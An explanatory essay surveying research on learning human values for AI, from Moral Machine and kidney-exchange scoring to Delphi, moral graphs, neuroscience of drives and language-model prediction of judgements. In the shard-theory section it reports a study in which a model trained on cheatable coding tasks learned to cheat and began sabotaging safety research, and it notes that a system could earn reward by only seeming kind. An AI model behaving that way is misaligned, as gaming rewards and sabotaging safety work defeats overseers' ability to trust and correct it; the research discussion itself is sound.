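The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Then, among the solutions that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because they hadn't asked anyone whether, say, two young patients should come before three old ones.

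In simulations of five years of matching, the original and modified algorithms each matched about 62% of pairs. But the modified one matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Most of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, since both algorithms usually matched the others.

Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using the scores as measures of benefit. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's score is nine times higher, but this doesn't mean that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable. The objection is right in principle, and the size of the scores can change a decision. Under the original scores, saving the highest- and lowest-ranked patients (1 + 0.003) beats saving two second-ranked patients (0.24 + 0.24). If the scores kept the same order but were almost equal,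 falling from 1 and 0.999 to 0.993, saving the two second-ranked patients would win by 1.998 to 1.993.

Freedman and colleagues had already run their simulation with both sets of scores and found very little difference, so only the ranking seems to matter much for breaking ties. They still advised against using their results in a real exchange before involving doctors, patients and donors and getting expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

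### What the kidney models miss

A model with a single weight for each attribute assumes that people add up pros and cons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the researchers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. For some, dependents mattered only if they were young.

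People also had different reasons for considering the same attribute. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested they wouldn't look after the new kidney, and others because it made the patient partly responsible for their illness. These two groups could have identical weights in the model but disagree about a patient who had since stopped drinking. A learner that has only the weight can't predict how either group would judge that patient.

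Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about an attribute while explaining their reasons. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then decided during a comparison that those hours were a sign of quality of life. These changes differ from the inconsistency that Boerstler and colleagues found by repeating questions. A survey that records only choices would miss both the change and the reason for it.

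Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that allows for such rules. It first transforms each attribute, for example by reducing the number of dependents to some or none, and then adds up the results. One attribute can change how the model treats another. The researchers fitted separate models to 55 people from Boerstler and colleagues' studies and to five simulated decision-makers whose rules they knew:

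| Model | 15 people, four attributes | 40 people, five attributes | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per attribute (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Rule-based model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The rule-based model predicted simulated choices better than the logistic model did, but it had almost no advantage in predicting real people's choices. According to the rule-based model, one participant seemed to consider the years of life a patient would gain only if the patient had no dependents. A logistic model couldn't represent this rule, but its accuracy was nearly the same (76%, compared with 78% for the rule-based model).

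This partly supports the simpler models, since a list of weights may be enough for a system that only has to predict choices similar to those it has already seen. But people can't easily check whether a list of weights reflects their reasoning, and one interviewee worried about this, saying of AI systems, "They don't think like me." Because the models are nearly equally accurate, the choices alone provide little evidence about which rules people used. Cousins and colleagues call for studies of whether people understand and trust the models. These studies could also test whether people recognise their own reasoning in them.

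### A machine that judges everyday behaviour

Cars and kidney exchanges involve a narrow range of decisions. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a system meant to judge almost anything people do. A user typed a short description of an action, and Delphi replied with a verdict such as "It's wrong" or "It's rude".

Jiang and colleagues combined several existing datasets into a bank of 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, then trained a language model, Delphi, on it. On examples from the bank that it hadn't been trained on, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then one of the best language models. Delphi's judgements also varied with context. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong.

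"Correct" here means that Delphi's answer matched the crowdworkers'. GPT-3 hadn't been trained on the bank, so the comparison mainly shows that Delphi's training worked. It doesn't show how Delphi would handle questions unlike those in the bank, and the public soon asked many such questions. Users found, for instance, that Delphi would approve of genocide if they added that it would make everybody happy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the system was inconsistent and had pervasive biases.

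Its judgements also depended on which situations the datasets covered. *Moral foundations theory*, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, can help to check that coverage. The theory holds that people's moral judgements draw on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. In American surveys, liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weighted the concerns more evenly. A learner trained on questions that leave out loyalty and sanctity could therefore underestimate how much people disagree.

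The Moral Machine has such a gap. Its dilemmas tested concern for the number of victims and respect for traffic law, but they barely tested loyalty, because none of the victims was the visitor's own child or spouse. Delphi's bank was much broader. In one of its main sources, *Social Chemistry 101*, annotators labelled everyday rules of conduct with the moral foundations they involved. But the situations in that dataset came largely from English-language internet forums and an advice column, and crowdworkers in the United States judged them.

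Psychologists still disagree about the right list of moral foundations, and the theory doesn't specify how much weight each should have. The theory is more useful to a designer as a checklist of topics to ask about than as a source of answers.

Talat and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that even a diverse and representative set of judgements would only describe what people think. This is the main objection to Delphi, and covering every topic wouldn't answer it. Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a descriptive system, but it also judged new situations. A user who asks whether an action is wrong will naturally take the reply as a moral verdict. Jiang and colleagues also marked some of Delphi's answers as approximately correct, which requires a standard other than what people say.

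Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed working out moral principles from people's judgements and then using the principles to correct some of those judgements. They describe Delphi as a first step that supplies only the judgements, to which later systems could add principles such as requirements of justice. The plan is coherent, but the public version of Delphi gave verdicts without those principles. Rawls also wanted to start from the considered judgements of informed and impartial people, a standard most crowdwork cannot meet.

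### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect something closer to considered judgements. They asked what a chatbot should pay attention to when choosing a good response, rather than what it should say. They count these considerations as values and distinguish them from preferences, goals and norms.

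A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the method on three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Each participant discussed a request with another chatbot, which summarised what they thought mattered on a "values card". Participants then read short stories about someone who had moved from acting on one card to acting on another, and said whether that person had become wiser.

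The researchers combined the answers into a *moral graph*. Each link in it has the form

(context, card 1, card 2)

and means that participants considered card 2 wiser than card 1 in that context. For example, a card about helping the girl find people who had faced the same decision might rank above one about giving her the facts. A model could then follow the wisest card for each context, without a single ranking of values that has to hold everywhere. This avoids one problem with fixed weights.

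About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although the researchers hadn't said whose experience should count.

These results are encouraging for the procedure, but they measure how people felt about it. No model was trained on the graph, so the trial provides no evidence that such a model would give better advice. A language model also drafted the cards and the stories. A well-written story about personal growth may persuade people that the second value is wiser when a different story could have persuaded them of the opposite. Participants could reject a story's conclusion, which is some protection. A better test would present stories in both directions for each pair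 of cards and check whether people's verdicts stayed the same.

### Did the question fix the answer?

All four projects limited what people could say, but only for the Moral Machine have researchers tested the effect directly:

| Project | What people could say | What they couldn't say | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Which of two groups to save | That the car should ignore a feature | Strong for gender, fitness and status, mixed for age |
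| Kidney exchange | Which of two patients to save, given three attributes | That other attributes matter, or that the patients have equal claims | Indirect |
| Delphi | How acceptable a briefly described action is | What else they would need to know | Not tested directly |
| Moral graph | What to pay attention to, and which value is wiser | Which comparisons to make | Not tested directly |

The indirect evidence about kidneys concerns patients' dependents. Only 18 of Freedman and colleagues' 100 participants suggested dependents as a reason for priority, so the researchers left them out of the comparisons. But when Keswani and colleagues asked about dependents in their interviews, more than half of the 20 participants considered them relevant. People answer an open question with what comes to mind, which may differ from what they would consider important if someone mentioned it. Freedman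 and colleagues recognised this problem. They also recognised that using age as an example in the instructions had probably led more participants to suggest it.

Nobody has tested how kidney judgements would change if people could choose a lottery between the two patients. After Bigman and Gray's results, this seems an obvious experiment to run before anyone uses such scores, and it would be easy because it needs only one more button on the screen. More generally, before a developer treats a pattern of choices as a value, people should have had the chance to say that the feature behind the pattern shouldn't count.

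### Public input to today's chatbots

The developers of the main chatbots write long documents that set out how their models should behave and serve as *alignment targets*. They have consulted the public about these documents, using more open-ended questions than those in the Moral Machine. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic turned the most popular proposals into a set of principles, which overlapped with its own by about half, and trained a model on them. In tests, that model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about equally capable.

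This remained a research project. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. No public vote determined its contents. The constitution relies mainly on explaining the company's reasons to the model.

OpenAI's staff likewise write its Model Spec. In 2025 the company checked the document against the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries, whom it asked to judge possible responses to sensitive requests. Their views mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and decided against others.

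## Does it help to know where values come from in the brain and in evolution?

Moral surveys and public consultations record the values people report, and those reports depend partly on the question. A few researchers have instead studied how people come to have values. If they understood this, they might learn what nearly everyone cares about, which a value learner could use. They might also be able to distinguish a person's values from their habits and mistakes, which can't be done from behaviour alone.

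### From evolution to feelings

Sotala, who criticised the economist's concept of preference, also proposed a definition of values to replace it. His argument starts with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but no animal can observe how an action will affect that number. It can only learn from signals it does receive, such as pain or a sweet taste. Sotala therefore expects evolution to favour

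the reward function r that maximises the average of F(life of an animal that learns from r)

where F measures reproductive success and the average covers the surroundings the animal might be born into. In one simulation he cites, agents could do nothing useful for their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function paid them for practising simple skills that they would need later, which may be why children enjoy play for its own sake.

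The next step is learning to predict rewards. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a signal at one moment, while the *value* of a situation is all the reward someone can expect from then on, given how they will behave. Suppose eating warm bread gives a reward of 10, and each step of delay reduces its value by a tenth. Standing at the bakery counter gives no reward but has a value of 9, and the street outside has a value of 8.1. Someone who has learned these values has a reason to walk down the street, even though being there gives no reward.

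Nobody can learn a separate value for every situation, so the brain has to group situations together. Sotala suggests that people form concepts partly by grouping situations that lead to similar rewards. He points to a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind that represented two *Space Invaders* screens as similar if they had about the same value, even when they looked different. But DeepMind had trained the system to predict value, so the result is weak evidence about human concepts.

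Finally, concepts acquire good or bad feelings. On Sotala's account, a person's values are concepts that cover situations in which they have received rewards, and the brain stores at least part of each concept's value as the feeling attached to it. These feelings spread much as value spreads from the bread to the street. Someone who is afraid of snakes may refuse to visit the zoo, and later feel anxious whenever a friend might suggest going. Some concepts keep their appeal after the original reward has gone. For example, a woman who took up cooking for the praise might later live alone. Sotala would call cooking an intrinsic value if she kept doing it, and only an instrumental one if she stopped.

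### Wanting and liking

Much of the evidence that wanting and liking are separate in the brain comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. He judged liking by facial expressions, since rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, no longer sought food and would have starved without help, yet they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. Mice with too much dopamine worked harder for sweet food but showed no extra sign of enjoying it.

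The separation may be less complete in people. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave 27 volunteers drugs that raise or block dopamine and found that the drugs changed how much pleasure they got from music.

A learner that observes someone checking their phone a hundred times a day can infer only that they want to, not that they like it. Sotala puts liking first because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. But a man who nurses his dying father may enjoy almost none of it and still value it more than anything else he does. Brain research can show that wanting and liking differ, but choosing between them requires a normative assumption.

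Feelings also depend on the state of the body. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when their bodies run short of salt, they start to want it even before tasting it in that state. A learner that recorded only past rewards would predict that the rats would avoid the water.

### A learner that maps feelings

Sotala sketches a learner based on this account. It first learns what a person finds rewarding, including food, relief from pain, emotions and moral intuitions. It then maps the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and uses the map to rank outcomes. If it is uncertain about an unfamiliar outcome, it estimates how much reward the person would get from living with it, and uses that estimate to predict how they would come to value it.

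A person's values often conflict. Abortion may feel wrong to someone when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. The learner would predict which side would feel stronger after the person had gone back and forth between them. Sotala accepts that the answer might depend on the order in which the person considered things, so a person may have no single final set of values.

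Estimating future reward is dangerous because people might get the most reward if the learner rewired their brains. As a safeguard, Sotala has the learner also judge its actions by the person's present values and avoid any that the person would reject. But this check relies on the same map the learner uses to plan, so if the map wrongly shows that someone wouldn't mind an action, the check will fail too.

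Sotala lists eight criteria for any account of values that a learner could use, and judges his own by them:

| An account of values should | Sotala's verdict on his own |
|---|---|
| Be psychologically realistic | Partly. It omits less emotional kinds of moral reasoning, and the brain may have several learning systems |
| Allow for differences between people | Yes, because different things reward different people |
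| Be testable | Not yet. It is too unspecific to make new predictions |
| Fit existing theories | Moderately |
| Cover every kind of value | Yes, because any concept can be a value |
| Cover inner conflict and desires about desires | Partly. It doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires |
| Cover changing values | Yes, because the brain keeps updating them |
| Extend old values to new situations | Possibly, by simulating the person in them |

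The third and fifth rows are connected. If any concept can be a value, hardly anything a person did would count against the account. Researchers could make it testable by changing the feeling attached to a concept, for example by pairing it with unpleasant pictures, and seeing whether people's considered judgements change even after they learn what the experimenter did. If their judgements didn't change, feelings would be a poor guide to values.

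### Seven systems that mammals share

The account does not specify what the original rewards are. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose an answer from affective neuroscience, the study of emotion in the brain. They informally divide human values into those shared with other mammals, those added by human thought, and those added by thousands of years of culture. They suggest giving a learner the mammalian values as its starting guess and letting it learn the rest by observation.

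For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems described by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven:

| System | What it does |
|---|---|
| Seeking | Drives exploration and the search for food, shelter and much else |
| Rage | Directs an animal against a specific threat |
| Fear | Makes an animal freeze and later flee |
| Lust | Drives courtship and mating |
| Care | Makes looking after offspring and loved ones rewarding |
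| Panic/grief | Makes separation painful, which pushes animals towards company |
| Play | Builds bonds and skills in the young |

All seven depend largely on regions deep in the brain, which differ less between species than the cortex does.

With a better starting guess, the learner would need fewer examples and so make fewer mistakes while learning. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that notices the nutritional value of the family pet but not the family's affection for it. Suppose the pet is a rabbit, and people are three times as likely to stroke a pet rabbit as one kept for food. A robot that starts out 50% sure the rabbit is a pet must see someone stroke it five times to become more than 99% sure. If knowledge of the care system lets the robot start at 95%, it needs to see this only twice.

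The same guess slows learning where it is wrong. On a farm that keeps rabbits for meat, equally strong evidence in the other direction would convince the undecided robot after five observations, but the robot with the guess would need seven. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that life on a farm can blur the line between pets and food. The seven systems show that people tend to care about those close to them, but not who or what counts as close.

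Sarma and Hay also hope that many conflicts between people are shallow. If one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian, the first may just want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. This will sometimes work, but two families who want the same house are in conflict because they value the same thing, so finding shared mammalian values beneath a dispute wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

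### Have the underlying findings held up?

Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, argued that researchers should first repeat the important experiments behind this programme, starting with "linchpin" results whose replication would raise confidence in a whole body of work. They had reason to worry, because in 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported that only 36% of its repeats of 100 psychology studies found significant effects, compared with 97% of the original studies. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, called a replication effort the most immediate next step and opened a public project to collect candidate studies.

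Since then, the findings closest to moral psychology have held up worst. Sarma and Hay cite a 2008 paper in which disgust made people's moral judgements harsher. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined the experiments on this effect and found that it was very small and vanished once they allowed for unpublished failures. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) then had 11 research groups test whether a disgustingly bitter drink makes people judge more harshly, and found no effect.

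Sotala relies on a story by Jonathan Haidt about adult siblings who have sex once, in secret and with no harm to anyone. People condemn them but struggle to say why, which Haidt took as a sign that feelings come first and reasons afterwards. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that most people didn't believe that no harm would follow, so they did have a reason. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2017) still got some people to admit that they couldn't justify their verdict. People do sometimes condemn an act without being able to say why, but less often than Haidt's account suggests.

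Other findings have replicated more reliably. Emir Efendić and colleagues (2022) largely confirmed an experiment on feelings and risk, in which people who learned that a technology had greater benefits also judged it to be safer. Many laboratories have found that dopamine cells respond to the difference between expected and actual reward, and that stimulating certain sites deep in the brain makes various mammals attack or flee.

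Replicating the animal studies can't settle what their results mean. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people construct emotions from learned concepts and bodily sensations, and that researchers have read too much into these studies. She could accept that stimulating a circuit in a cat's brain makes it attack every time and still deny that the same circuit is what people mean by anger. Sarma and colleagues recognise this dispute and want experts to work on such controversies as well as on replications. If Barrett is right, a value-learning system that starts with seven separate emotions sorts people's motives into the wrong categories.

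### Does the brain compute a single value?

Most value learners fit one reward function to a person's choices. If the brain itself puts every option on one scale, called a *common currency*, before choosing, that function would represent something the brain computes as well as being a convenient summary of the choices.

There is considerable evidence that the brain values different kinds of rewards on a common scale. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, responded to how much the chosen drink was worth to the monkey, whichever juice it was. If a monkey treated one drop of its favourite as worth three drops of the other, those cells fired about equally when it chose either amount. Oscar Bartra and colleagues (2013) combined 206 brain-imaging studies of people and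 found that a nearby region and the striatum, deeper in the brain, became more active as value rose, both for money and for rewards like food.

In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) reply that brain activity can follow value without representing it. For example, activity might rise with value because valuable options attract more attention and cause more excitement. Bartra and colleagues themselves found regions that responded to both very good and very bad outcomes, which suggests that those regions track how much is at stake.

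Hayden and Niv propose instead that brains usually learn what to do without calculating what anything is worth. Suppose a woman looking for a flat rules out everything above $1,500 a month, then takes the remaining one nearest her office. She never gives any flat a total score. An economist could still find scores that fit her choices, and a brain scan might show activity that matches those scores. Hayden and Niv accept that people can calculate values when a task requires it, but doubt that they do so by default.

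Experiments that interfere with the brain are more informative than correlations, but their results are mixed. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues (2020) stimulated monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex and shifted their choices in predictable directions. Matthew Gardner and colleagues (2017) switched off part of the same region in rats, and the rats kept choosing between foods as before. Some brain signals therefore clearly relate to value and sometimes influence choice, but nobody has shown that a single signal determines every kind of choice.

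*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that the brain's reward function has many components, such as food, water, sleep and affection. Most depend on need, so water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but much less so after a few glasses. The components also change over a lifetime. The paper suggests recovering them by combining inverse reinforcement learning with recordings of dopamine cells, but warns that brain data often fit several goals equally well. In one study, a language model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English matched the brain activity of English listeners equally well.

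A learner that only has to predict choices does not need a common currency. A single score will fit the flat-hunter's choices until an otherwise perfect flat next door to her office comes up for $1,510. The score could then rank that flat first, although she would never look at it because it is over her price limit.

### Values as a product of learning

Alex Turner, then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Quintin Pope argued instead that the best evidence about how a trained system will acquire values is how people acquire them, because people are the only known general intelligences with human values.

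CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises a theory that explains human values in terms of *shards*, which are influences on decisions that certain situations activate. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. After many such moments, the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve friends whenever friends come to mind. Different shards compete to influence what the person does.

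Turner and Pope argue that genes can't specify most values directly, because they can't encode in advance where an adult brain will store a concept such as "friend" or "death". Genes can supply only fairly simple reward signals and a way of learning. It follows that a person doesn't have to value reward itself. Someone might turn down a machine that would stimulate their reward system all day, because their friendship shard would weigh against never seeing their friends again. By the same reasoning, training an AI system with a reward won't necessarily make it value that reward. Its values depend on which thoughts the reward strengthened.

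Some evidence from AI fits this. Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a small network trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. They could partly control where the network went by changing the parts of it that tracked the cheese. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much but behaved far better elsewhere, so similar rewards for similar actions had produced different motives.

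These results show that a reward doesn't determine what a system will value, but many other theories could also fit them. Critics also say that shards are defined too vaguely to count or measure, and that much of the theory restates older ideas in new terms. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, argues that the theory fits simple conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on learning. For example, a person who becomes a vegetarian after reading one book may respond differently to meat everywhere, without a long series of rewards.

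Another objection is that people learn to cooperate among others of similar ability, who punish cheats and are hard to fool. A machine that could fool its trainers might earn rewards for only seeming kind. Defenders answer that developers choose every reward a system receives, so they have far more control than any parent. That control helps only when developers can tell good behaviour from a convincing imitation.

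### Copying the drives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that people learn their concepts from experience, but he puts more weight on innate rewards. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part holds dozens of innate drives, which differ by species. For example, Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* suggests that birds fed by their parents may have signals that teach them to follow those parents around. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes rejects the idea that a human-like AI would turn out well if a loving family raised it, because without the right drives, it wouldn't learn from the family what a child learns.

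It is hard to explain how simple circuits can respond to complicated thoughts. A person feels pleased to hear that someone finds them attractive, but the cortex stores that news in a pattern that genes could not have specified in advance. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) begins its explanation with fear of spiders. An innate circuit detects something scuttling and triggers alarm. Another part of the brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany the alarm and can then trigger it even when the circuit detects nothing, which is why a nearby spider is no less frightening when you close your eyes.

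He proposes that a similar process detects when someone is thinking about another person, and briefly treats the feelings they imagine as information about how that person feels. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the resulting rewards into four:

| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to like and admire me |
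| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

On this account, even sympathy has bad effects. Watching a friend suffer is unpleasant, so sympathy rewards a person for helping but also for looking away, deciding that the friend is fine, or no longer seeing the friend as a person. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval often keeps people from avoiding the discomfort in these ways. A machine with sympathy alone might therefore avoid finding out who is suffering. This warning is useful even if the details of the circuit are wrong, because any penalty for observed suffering creates the same incentive.

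Byrnes is confident about his division of the brain but calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and oversimplified. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he asks for brain-wiring maps and experiments to test his "armchair hypothesizing". In a talk, *Challenges for safe and beneficial brain like AGI*, he says he has no good answer yet for how rewards produce a sense of fairness or a desire for revenge.

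Experiments on animals have begun to identify the brain circuits behind simpler drives. Ding Liu and colleagues (2025) found cells in the mouse hypothalamus that were active while a mouse was isolated, and others that became active when it rejoined its companions. The need for company thus seems to work rather like thirst, building up when it is unmet and then subsiding. Finding the human circuits for sympathy or approval would be much harder, because researchers can't record from or switch off cells in people's brains as freely as they can in mice.

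In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues for copying human drives on the grounds that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. Because people also fight wars and favour their own groups, Mineault and colleagues want to copy only selected features of the brain. Choosing those features requires judging which human motives are good, and researchers can't determine that by studying the brain.

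It is also unclear whether copied drives would remain safe in a much more capable machine. One commenter on Byrnes's proposal for reward function design objects that a powerful system that maximises any single number will tend towards extreme solutions, however clever the number's design. Rewards that fade as needs are met, like those for water, might reduce that tendency, but they wouldn't stop a machine from making people look happy instead of helping them. A commenter on *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* also sees a massive gap between behaviour that people evolve or learn early and the hard part of alignment. For example, a toddler may comfort a crying friend without having the judgement needed to run a hospital.

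## Is the research still needed if language models already know what people value?

Most value-learning methods assume that the learner starts with almost no knowledge of people. Language models, however, are trained on a vast amount of human writing, in which people praise, blame, apologise and explain their decisions. A model can usually give a sensible answer about whether it's acceptable to read a friend's diary, without being given a value inventory. If models already have the knowledge that psychologists hoped to supply, designers may not need the psychologists' research.

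The argument that language models make this research unnecessary depends on how well they predict people. But even if a system predicted people's values perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether it acts on those values, or which of them should count.

### Predicting moral judgements

In an early study, Dillion and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from previous psychological research, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can also identify which moral foundations a text involves from a model's internal activity, even though nobody trained the model to represent them.

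Larger models tend to be closer to people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human answers to the Moral Machine's car-crash dilemmas and found that

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where D is the distance between the model's preferences and people's, and S is the model's size. A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to people, but halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. The formula accounts for only half of the variation in distance, so other differences between models matter too.

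High correlations can be misleading, because almost anyone can tell that injuring someone is worse than yelling at a waiter. The models may also have seen similar scenarios in training. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each, so that the text looked much the same but meant something different. Here are four of them, with average ratings from about −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral):

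| Original | Reworded | People's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.9, then 0.5 | −3.9, then −3.8 |
| Closing the elevator before an elderly neighbour gets in | An elderly mosquito | −2.4, then 1.2 | −3.5, then −3.3 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | Before buying food for one's children | 2.6, then −0.3 | 3.7, then 3.8 |
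| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | Taking his hand | −2.3, then −1.2 | −3.9, then −2.6 |

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and newer ones may well account for the mosquito. But the experiment shows that a model that does very well on familiar scenarios can do badly on slightly different ones.

A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), most models' verdicts on ethical questions closely matched those of the human majority, but the models differed from people in the moral grounds they gave. As the kidney interviews showed, people who agree about one patient for different reasons may disagree about the next, so a model that matches people's verdicts on old cases may not match them on new ones.

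### A general model of human choice

Language models might also supply a value learner's model of how people behave. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious attempt, Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained on the results of psychological experiments. The dataset describes 160 experiments in words, including gambles, memory tests and slot-machine games, and records more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

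The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, then on experiments that weren't in the training data. The scores are average log loss, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
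| A slot-machine game with a new number of machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that a model typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, and a score of 0.56 means about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models, which included a version of prospect theory, in all but one of the familiar experiments. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur predicted people's choices well in moral decisions and economic games that were new to it.

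However, Centaur predicts choices without separating values from mistakes. It may correctly predict that someone will choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but that doesn't show whether they value having the money now or are giving in to an impulse they'll regret. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to a learner that knows everything a person would do, so better prediction can't remove the problem. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a related criticism, describing Centaur as a step towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes that accurate predictions show human-like mechanisms.

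Centaur may still help psychologists find those mechanisms. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. Binz and colleagues used another language model to generate a hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert over the majority. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability, which fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A designer can check a rule like this for parts that people would call a mistake, which is much harder with a network of 70 billion parameters.

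### Whose answers can models predict?

Several research groups have tried to replace survey respondents with language models by describing a person to the model and having it answer as that person would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recounts how Argyle and colleagues (2023) reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys this way. Later studies found that the models' answers misrepresented some groups and changed with the order of the options. Models may also have memorised the published results they seem to predict.

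In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled out memorisation by registering their predictions before the 2026 survey took place. They used GPT-4.1 to simulate each of the 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county, prompting it with the person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions. The simulated people then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 1,161 real residents.

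The table shows how well the model ranked the questions in several ways. The last column shows how well one random half of the real residents predicted the other half, which is a rough ceiling for any prediction.

| Ranking of the 22 questions by | Model and residents | Two halves of the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
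| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The models predicted average answers and some of the differences between groups well. Two simple statistical methods based on the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19 for average answers. The failure on political differences counts somewhat less against the models, because conservatives and liberals hardly disagreed about these questions. Most of the questions concerned everyday matters such as local businesses, travel and opening windows, so the study provides little evidence about how well models predict moral disagreement.

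The failure to match the spread of answers is harder to excuse. Real residents' answers had an average variance of 0.10, but simulated residents' answers had only 0.06, even though each simulation drew on a real person's answers. Training the model on earlier surveys raised its score for ranking the questions by spread to about 0.44, but it still underestimated how much people differ.

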